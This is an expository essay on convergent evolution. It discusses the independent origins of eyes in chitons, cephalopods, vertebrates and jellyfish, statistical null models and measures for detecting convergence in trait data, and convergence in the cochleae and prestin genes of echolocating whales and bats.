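An earlier difference in the shell seems to have separated the chitons that evolved shell eyes from those that evolved eyespots. In most chitons, nerves from the sense organs leave each plate through slits along its edge. Most species with shell eyes have ten or fewer slits in the front plate, while all the species with eyespots that the researchers examined have between 14 and 21. In one eyespot lineage, the extra slits apparently came before the eyespots. Its ancestors probably already had 12 or 13 slits, and a living relative, *Chiton cumingsii*, has 14 slits and no eyespots. Varney and colleagues conclude that the number of slits committed each lineage to one kind of visual system, even though it had nothing to do with vision when it changed.

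The evidence for that order comes from only one of the two eyespot lineages. In the other, every species examined so far has eyespots, so there is no relative without them that could show whether the slits came first. Four origins are also too few to rule out coincidence. If two of the four lineages had received eyespots at random, the type of visual system would still have matched slit number perfectly one time in three. The explanation is plausible mainly because additional sense organs need openings for their nerves. If it is right, each kind of visual system evolved twice partly because of the shells that chitons had inherited. A biologist who knew only about the two origins of shell eyes could easily have mistakenly concluded that chitons have no other way to see.

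## Did eyes evolve independently?

Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are far more distantly related than any two chitons, yet both have camera eyes. A camera eye is a single chamber in which a lens focuses light on a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells. According to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods had no image-forming eye, so by the usual test the camera eye evolved at least twice. But the two eyes share some genes and perhaps some cell types, and experiments on one of those genes in the 1990s convinced the Swiss biologist Walter Gehring that all eyes have a single origin.

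### Two camera eyes compared

Cephalopod and fish eyes have nearly the same optical design, but most of their other parts differ. Nilsson, in *The Evolution of Eyes*, describes the cephalopod eye as practically indistinguishable in shape from that of a fish.

| Part | Vertebrates | Cephalopods | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optics | One lens focuses an image on a retina | One lens focuses an image on a retina | Yes |
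| Lens | Develops from skin | Develops from skin | Yes, but the proteins differ |
| Origin of the retina | Brain | Skin | No |
| Direction the photoreceptors face | Away from the light | Towards the light | No |
| Part of the photoreceptor that catches light | A modified cilium | Microvilli | No |
| Light-sensitive molecule | An opsin holding a form of vitamin A | An opsin holding a form of vitamin A | Yes, but from different opsin families |
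| First processing of the image | In the retina | In the optic lobes of the brain | Not in place, perhaps in function |

The retina's origin helps to explain which way it faces. A vertebrate's retina grows out of the brain, and its nerve fibres leave on the side facing the light. Light has to cross several layers of cells to reach the photoreceptors, and the eye has a blind spot where the fibres pass out of it. A cephalopod's retina grows from the embryo's outer layer. *Eye Development in Sepia officinalis Embryo* (Imarazene, Andouche and colleagues, 2017) describes how a patch of this layer in cuttlefish sinks inwards and closes into a hollow ball, the deepest part of which becomes the retina. The nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina, so the eye has no blind spot.

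Both kinds of photoreceptor need many layers of membrane, because a single membrane packed with opsin catches very little of the light that passes through it. Vertebrate rods and cones get these layers by enlarging a cilium, a hairlike projection supported by microtubules. Cephalopod photoreceptors instead have thousands of microvilli, tiny fingerlike projections supported by actin. Nilsson knows of no intermediates between the two and concludes that layered membranes evolved at least twice.

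Vertebrates and cephalopods rely on different kinds of photoreceptors for sight, but they inherited both kinds. All major animal groups except sponges have both ciliary photoreceptors and rhabdomeric ones, which have microvilli. Nilsson therefore places both in a common ancestor that lived shortly after 800 million years ago.

### The Pax6 experiments

Geneticists have known since 1915 of a mutation called *eyeless* that reduces or removes the eyes of fruit flies. Mice have a similar mutation, *Small eye*, and people with the hereditary condition aniridia have a reduced iris. In the early 1990s researchers found that all three affect versions of one gene, *Pax6*. It codes for a transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and turns other genes on or off. Damage to a gene can disrupt eye development for many reasons, so Gehring wanted to know whether *Pax6* could also start it.

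In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Gehring reported switching on *eyeless* in the wrong parts of a fly. An adult fly's legs, wings and antennae grow from pouches of cells in the larva called imaginal discs. The researchers used flies that made a yeast protein, GAL4, in these discs, and gave them an extra copy of *eyeless* that GAL4 would activate. Gehring recalls in *New Perspectives on Eye Development and the Evolution of Eyes and Photoreceptors* that they failed for several months before eyes appeared on the legs, wings and antennae. Callaerts later recorded electrical responses to light from some of the eyes on the antennae, which showed that they worked.

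The mouse version of the gene also produced eyes in flies, and they were the compound eyes of a fly. The mouse gene served only as the switch, and the other genes needed to build an eye, about 2,000 by Gehring's estimate, still came from the fly. In a later experiment, frog embryos injected with RNA from the fly's two *Pax6* genes developed extra retina and lens tissue.

### Gehring's argument for a single origin

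Gehring concluded that the eyes of all bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side, including vertebrates, insects and molluscs) descend from one simple eye. A transcription factor such as *Pax6* can control any gene that has the right binding site, so vision doesn't require *Pax6* in particular. If *Pax6* controls eye development in flatworms, flies and humans, they probably inherited this from a common ancestor. *Sine oculis*, a gene that *Pax6* controls, also helps to form eyes in vertebrates and invertebrates, and flatworms cannot regrow their eyes when researchers block it.

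Gehring also argued that eyes were unlikely to have evolved separately many times. Following Darwin, he took the simplest eye to be one photoreceptor cell beside one pigment cell, as in some living flatworms. Natural selection cannot favour such an eye until its parts have come together, so he thought its origin must have been a very unlikely accident. Zoologists had estimated that eyes evolved separately 40 to 65 times, which would require the same accident each time. Camera, compound and mirror eyes all occur among bivalves (clams, scallops and their relatives), and he thought this made separate origins even less likely.

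On his account, the different kinds of eye arose later, as new genes joined the pathway between *Pax6* at the top and the genes for opsins at the bottom. Some of these new genes came from duplication. Flies have two versions of *Pax6*, one of which now switches on the other, while grasshoppers have only one. Other genes already had a different job, such as the gene for a protein in the fly's lens. That protein belongs to a family of proteins from the insect's outer covering.

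### What the shared gene explains

Gehring's point about the arbitrary switch reverses the argument from convergence, because a similarity that is not needed for the task is good evidence of common ancestry. But the ancestor may have passed on only the gene. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, argue that *Pax6* is older than the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods, and that each lineage separately recruited it for camera eyes. They compare it to *Distal-less*, a gene involved in making butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and vertebrate limbs, although nobody regards these as the same organ. They also point out that insects and vertebrates build eyes with different gene networks, neither of which is common to all bilaterians. On this view, *Pax6* is a case of deep homology.

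*Pax6* also helps form the pancreas, nose and brain. Gehring used these other roles to explain why *C. elegans*, an eyeless worm, still has the gene. Yet the worm's *Pax6* can produce eyes in flies too. This weakens the evidence from swapping genes between species, because a gene that can start an eye in a fly doesn't necessarily do so in the animal it came from.

It is harder to believe that different lineages separately recruited a whole set of the same genes than that they recruited just one. Kiefer (2010) notes in *Primer and interviews* that the eye-development networks of flies and mice share several genes besides *Pax6*. However, three of the shared genes also work together in the developing nose. The set may have helped to build sense organs in general, in which case any lineage evolving an eye could have recruited it.

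In Nilsson's account, the first eyes evolved through a series of useful steps, so no unlikely accident was needed. A photoreceptor is useful even without dark pigment, because an animal can use it to sense whether it is day or night and how deep it is in the water. Dark pigment on one side makes the cell sensitive to the direction of light, so the animal can turn towards or away from it. Several such cells pointing in different directions already make a crude eye. Selection could have favoured each step in many lineages.

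Even if all eyes descend from a two-celled eye, as Gehring proposed, the camera eye still evolved more than once. Gehring himself accepted that eyes had partly converged after their common origin. Powell and Mariscal's test is whether a shared gene shapes the similar feature itself. *Pax6* does not seem to, since it can start a faceted eye in a fly and a lens and retina in a frog. In cuttlefish embryos, Imarazene and colleagues found *Pax6* and three of its partner genes active in the area of the early eye but not in the retina. So *Pax6* may help determine where an eye forms, while other genes make it a camera eye.

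### Cell types in a squid's visual system

Cell types can also be older than the organs that contain them. To look for such cells, Gavriouchkina and colleagues recorded which genes were active in 98,537 individual cells from the retina, brain and blood of a bobtail squid. They found only four retinal cell types. Two were photoreceptors with different opsins, and none were neurons that process the image. The adult optic lobe had 26 cell populations, 22 of them neurons.

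A century ago the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal saw that the outer part of a cephalopod's optic lobe resembles the inner part of a vertebrate's retina, and he named that part of the lobe the "deep retina". This led to the prediction that some cells in the lobe would send signals back to the eye. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found a likely signal, a small protein called FMRF-amide. They detected it in the retina but found the RNA needed to make it only in the optic lobe, which suggests that cells there produce it and send it to the eye. It may adjust the output of neighbouring photoreceptors, as horizontal cells do in vertebrates, but nobody has yet shown what it does in squid.

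The squid's lens is made of two classes of protein with separate origins. One evolved from the enzyme glutathione S-transferase and occurs only in cephalopods. The squid has 193 copies of the gene for this protein, in two clusters. The other class resembles a different enzyme, aldehyde dehydrogenase, and occurs only in the branch of animals that includes molluscs and segmented worms. Vertebrates belong to neither group, so they must make their lenses from other proteins. A lens needs a large amount of a suitable protein, but evidently not a particular one.

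To find out whether any of the neurons had a common origin, the researchers compared the squid's cells with those of chickens, mice and flies. Most neurons resembled others from the same species more than any from another species, which suggests that each lineage developed most of its types separately. There were a few exceptions, and the researchers propose that the ancestor of all bilaterians already had four relevant types of cell:

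- ciliary photoreceptors;
- rhabdomeric photoreceptors;
- a neuron that received signals from photoreceptors, and gave rise to the bipolar cells of the vertebrate retina and some dopamine-producing neurons in squid;
- a neuron one step further on, which gave rise to the vertebrate's ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells and at least two other populations in squid.

The evidence for the two neurons is mixed. Overall gene activity links the vertebrate's bipolar cells to the squid's dopamine-producing neurons. But three genes typical of bipolar cells are active in the squid populations that the proposal assigns to the other ancestral neuron. Similar gene activity also does not show that the cells do the same job, as the researchers say of the bipolar cells.

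### Did the vertebrate retina come from a median eye?

The vertebrate retina combines both ancient kinds of photoreceptor. Rods and cones are ciliary, while the ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain, seem to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors. *The Origin of the Vertebrate Eye* proposes that rhabdomeric cells began to receive signals from ciliary ones, then lost their own light-catching structures and only passed signals on.

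Kafetzis and colleagues (2026), writing in *Current Biology*, propose a place where the two kinds could have come together. Early bilaterians had mainly rhabdomeric photoreceptors in the eyes at the sides of the head. Their ciliary photoreceptors were mostly near the midline, had no pigment and did not serve vision. The proposal is that the vertebrate retina evolved from a light-sensitive organ on the midline that already contained both kinds. The sequence has four steps:

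1. An ancestor that burrowed and filtered food from the water lost the eyes at the sides of its head, but kept light-sensitive cells on top.
2. Its descendants began to swim, and a cup formed on each side of the median organ. The cups sensed the direction of light, which helped the animals to stay upright.
3. The cups moved to the sides of the head and became retinas.
4. The part left in the middle became the pineal gland, which still senses light in fish.

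If this is right, the vertebrates' ancestors lost whatever paired eyes the first bilaterians had and later evolved new ones from a different organ, which makes vertebrate and cephalopod eyes even more independent than the textbooks suggest. Nilsson, a co-author of the proposal, says in Lund University's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* that nobody knows whether the lost eyes could form images or were just light-sensitive cells. The proposal would also explain why a vertebrate's retina grows from the brain.

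Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved, told The New York Times (2026) that "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing cells from the pineal gland and the retina in many vertebrates, since the cells should be very similar if a single organ gave rise to both the gland and the retina. The researchers have begun this comparison in zebrafish. But such a similarity would also fit other accounts. *Vision and retina evolution* traces the pineal gland and the paired eyes to clusters of sensory cells that diverged after the whole genome duplicated. *Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* suggests that the paired eyes reused the gene networks of a median eye.

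The order in which the parts evolved may be a better test. Kafetzis and colleagues think that bipolar cells, which connect the ciliary and rhabdomeric parts of the circuit, are older than the retina. But in hagfish, an early branch of the vertebrates, photoreceptors reportedly connect directly to ganglion cells. *Cis-regulatory basis* takes this as evidence that bipolar cells evolved after the first paired eyes.

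Fossils have not settled the question either. *An enigmatic translocation of the vertebrate primordial eye field* anticipated evidence that the earliest vertebrates had a median eye. Palaeontologists have since described vertebrates from 518 million years ago with four eyes, two at the sides of the head and two on top, all with lenses and retinas. The median-eye proposal did not predict the second pair, although Nilsson speculates that it might have arisen after a genome duplication. These animals lived roughly 40 million years after the supposed burrowing ancestor, so they cannot show directly what eyes it had.

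### Eyes in jellyfish

Jellyfish belong to the Cnidaria, a group that includes corals and sea anemones and split off before vertebrates and molluscs separated. *Prolific Origination of Eyes in Cnidaria* (Picciani et al., 2018) used a large phylogeny of the group to infer that eyes evolved in it at least eight times. The ancestors had no eyes but already sensed light with scattered cells, and different lineages recruited different opsin genes when they evolved eyes.

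Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses, although they have no head and no proper brain. Each animal has four clusters of eyes, and each cluster has two eyes with lenses and four simpler ones without. According to National Geographic's *Inside the Eye* (2016), Nilsson and his team showed in 2007 that *Tripedalia cystophora* uses its lower lensed eyes to spot obstacles such as mangrove roots. A weight at the bottom of each cluster keeps the upper lensed eye pointing upwards.

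Box jellyfish eyes see little detail. Nilsson explains that the lens in such an eye mainly serves to gather enough light, so it does not have to focus sharply. Box jellyfish are therefore another example of a single-chambered eye with a lens, but not of an eye that forms a sharp image.

When Gehring wrote in 2005, nobody had found a true *Pax6* gene in a jellyfish or coral. The jellyfish *Tripedalia* has a related gene, *PaxB*, which is active in its eyes and can also trigger eye development in flies. Gehring thought *PaxB* might resemble the ancestor of *Pax6*. If jellyfish lack *Pax6*, an eye with a lens does not require that gene, though it might still require one from the same family.

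### Which parts are independent cases

Nilsson infers that animal opsins arose once, about 800 million years ago, and that later lineages inherited them. Opsins therefore count as only one case, and their presence in every animal eye is no evidence that sight requires them. Bacteria even have light-sensitive proteins, also called opsins, that belong to an unrelated family.

*Pax6* also counts as a single case, since bilaterians inherited the gene from a common ancestor. Different lineages may well have recruited it separately for their eyes, but that would be close to Gouldian repetition, because they all drew on the same inherited genes.

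Photoreceptors evolved layered membranes twice, once on cilia and once on microvilli. Both kinds are older than the many eyes that contain them, so those eyes are not additional cases of independent evolution. The neurons that process images are harder to classify. If vertebrates and squid inherited two types from a common ancestor, each of those types counts as one origin, while the many later types and their arrangement in a retina or an optic lobe evolved separately.

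Vertebrates and cephalopods independently evolved the lens, the retina as an organ, and the arrangement of the two in a single chamber. Their retinas develop from different tissues and their lenses contain different proteins, whether or not the median-eye proposal is correct. Box jellyfish are a third case of a lens in a single chamber. The shell eyes of chitons are two more, though they evolved in closely related lineages with similar shells. The vertebrate and cephalopod eyes are two cases of an eye that forms a sharp image.

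Two origins is far fewer than the 40 to 65 in the older estimate, but these two are unusually independent. Even so, both lineages evolved their eyes from cells that already detected light with opsins. A claim of necessity based on them should therefore be that an animal that already has such cells and needs a sharp image will evolve a lens in front of a retina.

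## Measuring whether forms are more alike than chance predicts

Many claims of convergence concern traits that vary by degree, such as skull shape, rather than traits that are either present or absent, such as the lens of an eye. Unrelated animals will sometimes resemble each other in skull shape and other graded traits by chance. Biologists therefore need a null model, which estimates how much likeness would arise without any shared pressure from the task. The null models below are for body measurements; protein sequences and artificial networks need their own.

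### Trait space and random evolution

Biologists usually begin by plotting each species as a point in a trait space, where each measurement is an axis. If there are only two measurements, such as skull length and width, the space is a flat graph. A space with six axes can't be drawn, but Pythagoras's theorem still gives the distance between any two species in it. When there are hundreds of measurements, researchers often use principal component analysis, which replaces them with new axes ranked by how much of the variation each captures.

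To find out whether two lineages have become more alike, researchers also need to know how alike their ancestors were. They rarely have the right fossils, so they estimate the ancestors' traits from those of the descendants, which is called ancestral reconstruction. The usual methods make each ancestor a weighted average of its descendants. Stayton points out in *Are our phylomorphospace plots so terribly tangled?* that such an ancestor can never fall outside the range of its descendants, even if the real one did. If every descendant of a large animal became small, these methods would reconstruct a small ancestor.

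The most common null model is Brownian motion, a random walk. In each short interval, a trait goes up or down by a random amount, regardless of its present value or history. If the trait changes at a rate $\sigma^2$, its variance after a time $t$ is $\sigma^2 t$. Two lineages that split a time $t$ ago have changed independently since, so the difference between them has a variance of $2\sigma^2 t$. Lineages therefore tend to drift apart, but many pairs grow more alike for long periods.

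A short calculation shows how many. Let $X$ be the difference between two lineages in one trait halfway through their separate history, and let $Y$ be the change in that difference since then. Under Brownian motion, $X$ and $Y$ are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. The lineages are closer today than they were at the halfway point if $|X+Y| < |X|$, which has a probability of

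$$\frac{\arctan 2}{\pi} \approx 0.35.$$

More than a third of all pairs would have become more alike by chance alone. The proportion falls to 28 per cent with two independent traits that change at the same rate, and to 7 per cent with ten, because random changes rarely reduce the differences in many traits at once.

The number of chance matches also depends on how many species are compared. Suppose any two species have a one-in-five chance of being close on any one trait, and they count as alike if they are close on every trait measured. Fifty species make 1,225 pairs. If a researcher measures two traits, about 49 of these pairs will be alike by chance, but if she measures six, the expected number falls to 0.08. The extra traits reduce chance matches only if she uses all of them, because two species are more likely to match on some subset of a longer list, as Speed and Arbuckle (2016) warn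 in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*.

In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated traits evolving by Brownian motion along random phylogenies and compared the results with measurements of lizard skulls. The simulations produced just as much convergence as the real data contained, even though the real sample included plant-eating lizards whose skulls were thought to have converged.

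Stayton later found the same problem in how biologists read plots of trait space. When they draw a phylogeny in such a plot, the branches often cross and tangle. Simulated branches also tangled under every model he tried, including a plain random walk, so tangling needs no special explanation. Some biologists had attributed it to limits on development or to particular kinds of adaptation, but without a null model they could not tell whether it needed such an explanation.

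### Measuring how much distance has closed

By Stayton's definition, two lineages have converged if they are now more similar than their ancestors were to each other. A software package called convevol can measure this in several ways, and its manual, by Brightly and Stayton, *Analysis of Convergent Evolution*, credits the methods to Stayton and to Grossnickle and colleagues. The newer of these are the Ct measures, the simplest of which is

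$$C_{t1} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{tip}}}{D_{\text{max.t}}},$$

where $D_{\text{tip}}$ is the distance in trait space between two species at the tips of the phylogeny, usually living ones. $D_{\text{max.t}}$ is the greatest distance between their lineages at any one earlier time. To find it, the software goes through the branching points on both lineages since their common ancestor. At each one it compares the reconstructed ancestor with an estimate of what the other lineage was like at that moment, and it keeps the largest distance.

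The package comes with simulated data on an invented group of species with six traits. Eleven of the species share a way of life, and in the simulation four of their traits were drawn towards the same values while the other two changed at random. For one pair of these species, the greatest earlier distance is 12.63 and the present distance is 4.98, so

$$C_{t1} = 1 - \frac{4.98}{12.63} \approx 0.61.$$

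The two lineages have closed about 61 per cent of the largest gap that ever separated them. A value of 1 would mean that the species are now identical in the measured traits, and a negative value would mean that they are further apart than at any earlier time examined.

The eleven species belong to three branches of the tree. Two species from the same branch probably inherited their way of life from a common ancestor, so only pairs from different branches are worth comparing. That leaves 36 pairs, and the software averages their values.

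A positive $C_{t1}$ is weak evidence of convergence by itself, because random evolution often brings lineages closer together. The software simulates Brownian motion on the same phylogeny many times, with rates estimated from the data, and calculates $C_{t1}$ for the same species each time. The p-value is the proportion of simulations that give a value at least as high as the observed value. The example uses only 25 simulations to save time, so if just one reached the observed value, the p-value would be 0.04.

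Published studies usually run more simulations. *Evolutionary Stability of the Shark Snout* used 1,000 to compare wobbegongs with angel sharks, two groups of flattened sharks that live on the sea floor. It measured the openings on the underside of the head and found a $C_{t1}$ of 0.608, with a p-value below 0.001.

A high value can still exaggerate convergence if one lineage changes before the other. For example, two lineages might start at 2 and 0 on a single axis and both evolve towards 12. The first reaches 12 while the second is still at 0, so the distance between them grows from 2 to 12. The second then moves to 11, which reduces the distance to 1. The result is $1 - 1/12 \approx 0.92$, but most of the gap that closed had opened only because the first lineage changed first.

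The software's conservative option avoids this by using the greatest distance found before the older of the two convergent groups split from its relatives. In the example, the result would be $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. This option leaves fewer times at which to measure, and sometimes none. In the simulated dataset, it rules out every comparison with one of the three branches. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing that branch's two species one at a time, but the worked example omits both species. The other two branches still show significant convergence, but with lower values and weaker significance.

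### Why the older measures could mistake divergence for convergence

Stayton's original C measures use the same formula, but they take the greatest distance between any two points on the two lineages, even if those points are millions of years apart. In 2024, Grossnickle and colleagues tested the measures on simulated evolution and found that they often labelled diverging lineages as convergent.

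Two invented lineages show how this happens. Both start at the centre of a space with two traits, and each moves in a straight line, one to the point (8, 3) and the other to (8, −3). They grow steadily further apart and end up 6 units from each other. But the first species is about 8.5 units from an early ancestor of the second, which was still near the centre. The older measure compares the present distance with that one:

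$$C_1 = 1 - \frac{6}{8.5} \approx 0.3.$$

The older measure gives a positive value for two lineages that never came closer together. If the newer measure compares them at the halfway point, when they were 3 units apart, it gives $C_{t1} = 1 - 6/3 = -1$, which correctly indicates divergence.

The simulation test may not reveal the mistake. Under Brownian motion, two separate lineages seldom move so far in roughly the same direction, so a $C_1$ of 0.3 may well be higher than most of the simulated values. The mistake is most likely for species with unusual forms, which are also the ones biologists are most likely to notice and test.

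The Ct measures reduce this problem but don't remove it. Grossnickle and colleagues found that unusual species were often more likely to count as strongly convergent whichever method they used. The Ct measures also need a dated phylogeny and work best when the lineages lived at about the same time, so they are a poor choice for comparing ichthyosaurs with dolphins, which appeared long after ichthyosaurs died out. Like the older measures, they depend on reconstructed ancestors, which may be less extreme than the real ones.

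### Peaks, angles and clusters

Other methods replace the random walk with a model of evolution towards a goal. In an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, a trait $X$ changes according to

$$dX = \alpha(\theta - X)\,dt + \sigma\,dB,$$

where $\sigma\,dB$ is the random part and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the trait is pulled towards a value $\theta$. Biologists usually interpret $\theta$ as an adaptive peak, a value that natural selection favours. A lineage is expected to cover half the distance to the peak in a time of $\ln 2/\alpha$. If separate lineages are heading for the same peak, the model treats them as convergent.

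Ingram and Mahler's *SURFACE* finds such peaks without requiring biologists to decide beforehand which species are convergent. Grouping species because they look alike and then testing whether they are alike in the same traits would be circular. SURFACE starts with one peak for the whole phylogeny and adds new ones as long as the better fit justifies the extra complexity. It then merges peaks wherever the simpler model does better. The method assumes that the traits evolve independently, and that the pull toward a peak and the rate of random change are the same throughout the tree.

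Ingram and Mahler tried it on 58 kinds of Hawaiian spider, using body size and two composite measurements of shape. It found three peaks that spiders from both main branches of the group had reached separately. The model fitted far better than Brownian motion, with a score of 410 against 517 on a scale where lower is better. They then ran the same analysis on data simulated without any true convergence. About a third of the datasets produced by Brownian motion contained as much apparent convergence as the spiders, and so did 29 per cent of those with peaks at random positions. So the good fit was no evidence that the spiders had converged more than chance would predict. (The analysis left out most of the traits in which these spiders are known to be convergent.)

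Grossnickle and colleagues also found that when they assigned diverging lineages to a shared peak, the resulting model often still fit the data better than simpler ones. A study that only compares the fit of models can therefore report convergence where there is none.

Castiglione, Serio and colleagues (2019), in *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data*, use angles in place of distances. Their method, search.conv, treats each species as an arrow from the centre of trait space, which for shape data is the average shape. The angle $\theta$ between arrows $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ (here $\theta$ has nothing to do with a peak) is

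$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{B}}{|\mathbf{A}||\mathbf{B}|}.$$

A small angle means that two species differ from the average in the same way. Under Brownian motion the angle should grow with the time since the species' last common ancestor, so search.conv divides it by the distance between them on the phylogeny. It then checks whether the result is smaller than 95 per cent of the results from 1,000 random pairs of species. Unlike the Ct measures, search.conv was designed for fossil as well as living species, and researchers can supply a real fossil as the ancestor instead of a reconstruction.

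The angle doesn't measure how far a species is from the average. A slightly flattened skull and an extremely flattened one could have an angle of zero between them. The angle between the two diverging lineages in the earlier example would stay at about 41 degrees even as the distance between them grew.

Castiglione and colleagues report that search.conv detected 95 per cent of simulated cases of convergence and gave false positives in 4 to 6 per cent of tests. They made some of those cases by copying part of a phylogeny, altering it slightly and attaching it to a distant branch. This produces groups of very similar species, so weaker convergence may be harder to detect. Some researchers now combine methods. *There may be many ways to be an herbivorous fish*, for example, applies both search.conv and the Ct measures to the body shapes of plant-eating fish, because the two methods rest on different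 assumptions.

The Wheatsheaf index, discussed in Anole Annals' *new papers on convergent evolution* (2014), measures how strongly a group of species that the researcher chose in advance has converged. It divides the average distance between all species in the phylogeny by the average distance between the chosen ones, after correcting for how closely they are related. A value well above 1 means that the chosen species cluster tightly. Randomly resampling the trait values gives a p-value.

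The index doesn't use reconstructed ancestors, so it avoids errors in reconstruction, but it can't show that the species became more alike over time. They might be alike because their lineages hardly changed. Speed and Arbuckle recommend looking at the history of a trait alongside any single measure of convergence, because such measures often fail to distinguish convergence from stasis.

### The inner ears of toothed whales

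Toothed whales find their prey by echolocation and hear the echoes with the cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear. In *Convergent evolution in toothed whale cochleae*, Park, Mennecart and colleagues (2019) asked whether species in similar surroundings had evolved cochleae of similar shape. They scanned the ears of 48 species, marked 371 points on each and reduced these to principal components. They ran SURFACE on the first two components, which contain about 29 per cent of the variation in shape, and found three convergent groups. They then tested these groups with the older C measures and the Wheatsheaf index, using 30 components that contain 95 per cent of the variation.

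| Group | Older C1 | p-value | Wheatsheaf index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale and most beaked whales | 0.216 | below 0.001 | 1.112 | 0.955 |
| True's and Cuvier's beaked whales | 0.350 | 0.003 | 1.432 | 0.460 |
| Pygmy and dwarf sperm whales, and Dall's porpoise | −0.211 | 0.999 | 1.632 | 0.335 |

Two of the groups are significantly convergent by the C measures, but none is by the Wheatsheaf index. Park and colleagues take the Wheatsheaf result to mean only that the convergence is not unusually strong. River dolphins, well known for evolving similar skulls independently, showed no significant convergence in the cochlea.

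The published C1 values need checking first, because the paper's text and table disagree. The text swaps the values for the first two groups and describes the third as having closed 21.1 per cent of the distance between its lineages, although the table gives that group a negative value. The paper defines C1 as running from 0 to 1, so a negative value should not occur.

The analysis should also be repeated with the Ct measures, including the conservative option, which would be easy because all the species are living and the phylogeny is dated. Until then, we can't rule out that the two significant results are cases of diverging lineages with unusual ears.

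The order of the tests is also a problem, because SURFACE picked out the groups for having similar cochleae and the C measures then tested whether those same cochleae were similar. The simulations repeated only the final test, on the same species each time. Leaving out the search for the most similar groups probably makes the p-values too small. A fairer test would also run SURFACE on every simulated dataset, as Ingram and Mahler did with the spiders.

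Sperm whales and beaked whales both have a tympanal recess, an enlarged space in the cochlea that other living toothed whales lack. This likeness may not be convergent. Most baleen whales also have the recess, so sperm whales and beaked whales may have kept it from the common ancestor of all whales. A phylogeny limited to toothed whales is poorly suited to testing this, so the analysis should include baleen whales and, if possible, fossils.

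Park and colleagues suggest that living in the deep ocean led to the shape of these ears, because species in the first group were more likely to live far from shore and dive below 1,000 metres. But that test counted each species separately, and all but one of the species in the group are beaked whales, which may have inherited both their ears and their diving from one ancestor. Cuvier's beaked whale also fits the explanation badly. It makes the deepest known dives of any mammal, to 2,992 metres, but SURFACE put it in a different group from the other deep divers. If that grouping is right, hearing in the deep ocean does not require one particular shape of cochlea.

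### Likeness and its cause

Even if all these problems were solved, a significant result would show only that the null model rarely produces so much similarity. Speed and Arbuckle list natural selection, shared biases in genes and development, and chance as possible causes of convergence. A small p-value makes chance less likely but does not distinguish between the other two. For example, the sticklebacks' repeated loss of the pelvis would be very unlikely under a random walk, but a fragile piece of inherited DNA explains much of it.

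Models with adaptive peaks also cannot show that selection made forms alike, despite their name. Their equation describes a trait that tends to return to a certain value. Selection could cause this, but so could a developmental system that seldom produces anything far from that value. Park and colleagues accept that the similar cochleae of their whales may have no functional cause. Finding one would require evidence beyond the shapes themselves, such as measurements of whether that shape of cochlea helps a whale hear at depth.

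Speed and Arbuckle propose looking at the range of conditions in which a trait recurs. If a form evolves repeatedly in many different habitats, where selection presumably differs, then something must be limiting the alternatives. That could be the physics of the task or a developmental bias that all the lineages share, whatever their habitat.

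## Testing for convergence in the genes of echolocating bats and whales

Toothed whales share echolocation with most bats, so biologists can look for convergence in the animals' genes as well as in the shape of their ears. An echolocating animal sends out short pulses of sound and listens for the echoes. If sound travels at a speed $c$ and an echo returns after a time $t$, the object that reflected it is at a distance of

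$$d = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

An echo that reaches a bat after 10 milliseconds comes from about 1.7 metres away. For a dolphin, the same delay means about 7.5 metres, because sound travels more than four times as fast in water. Small objects reflect short wavelengths best, so both animals rely on ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, and need ears that can detect it.

Bats and toothed whales almost certainly evolved echolocation separately. Dolphins are more closely related to cows and baleen whales, which do not echolocate, than to any bat. A single origin would mean that cows, horses, dogs and many other mammals had lost the ability.

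It is less clear how often echolocation evolved among bats. Most bats echolocate with calls from the larynx, but Old World fruit bats do not, though one genus, *Rousettus*, echolocates by clicking its tongue. Fruit bats are nonetheless close relatives of horseshoe bats, which have some of the most sophisticated echolocation known (Jones, Teeling and Rossiter 2013, *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*). Either two groups of bats evolved it separately, or the ancestor of all bats had it and fruit bats lost it. Part of the evidence for two origins is that the two groups seem to share convergent changes in hearing genes. It would be circular to accept that evidence and then use the same genes to test whether separate origins lead to the same changes. Comparing bats with whales avoids this problem.

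### Prestin and the 2010 discovery

The most studied of these genes codes for prestin, a protein in the outer hair cells of the cochlea. When the voltage across a cell's membrane changes, prestin changes shape, and the cell lengthens or contracts. This movement amplifies the vibrations that reach the cell. Experiments on mice without prestin suggest that prestin makes hearing about 100 times more sensitive, a gain of 40 decibels. Prestin works several orders of magnitude faster than proteins that depend on enzymes, because it turns voltage directly into movement.

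Bats and whales both inherited prestin from early mammals, so the protein is homologous, but its sequence could have converged. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A substitution replaces one amino acid with another at one position, or site, in the chain. Biologists can build a tree from a single protein by grouping species with similar sequences, and this tree usually resembles the true phylogeny.

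The Scientist's *Sonar links bats and whales* reported in 2010 that two teams had found a different tree using prestin. This tree places dolphins and porpoises beside horseshoe bats and apart from baleen whales. Jones and colleagues describe ten sites at which toothed whales and the horseshoe bats' group appear to have converged. The changes seem to be concentrated in voltage-sensing parts of the protein.

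Allard and Kumar (2026), in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, mention an earlier false tree of this kind, based on the digestive enzyme lysozyme. It grouped langur monkeys with cattle and their relatives, which also ferment leaves in the front part of the gut. However, false trees can have causes other than convergence, and proteins can converge without producing one.

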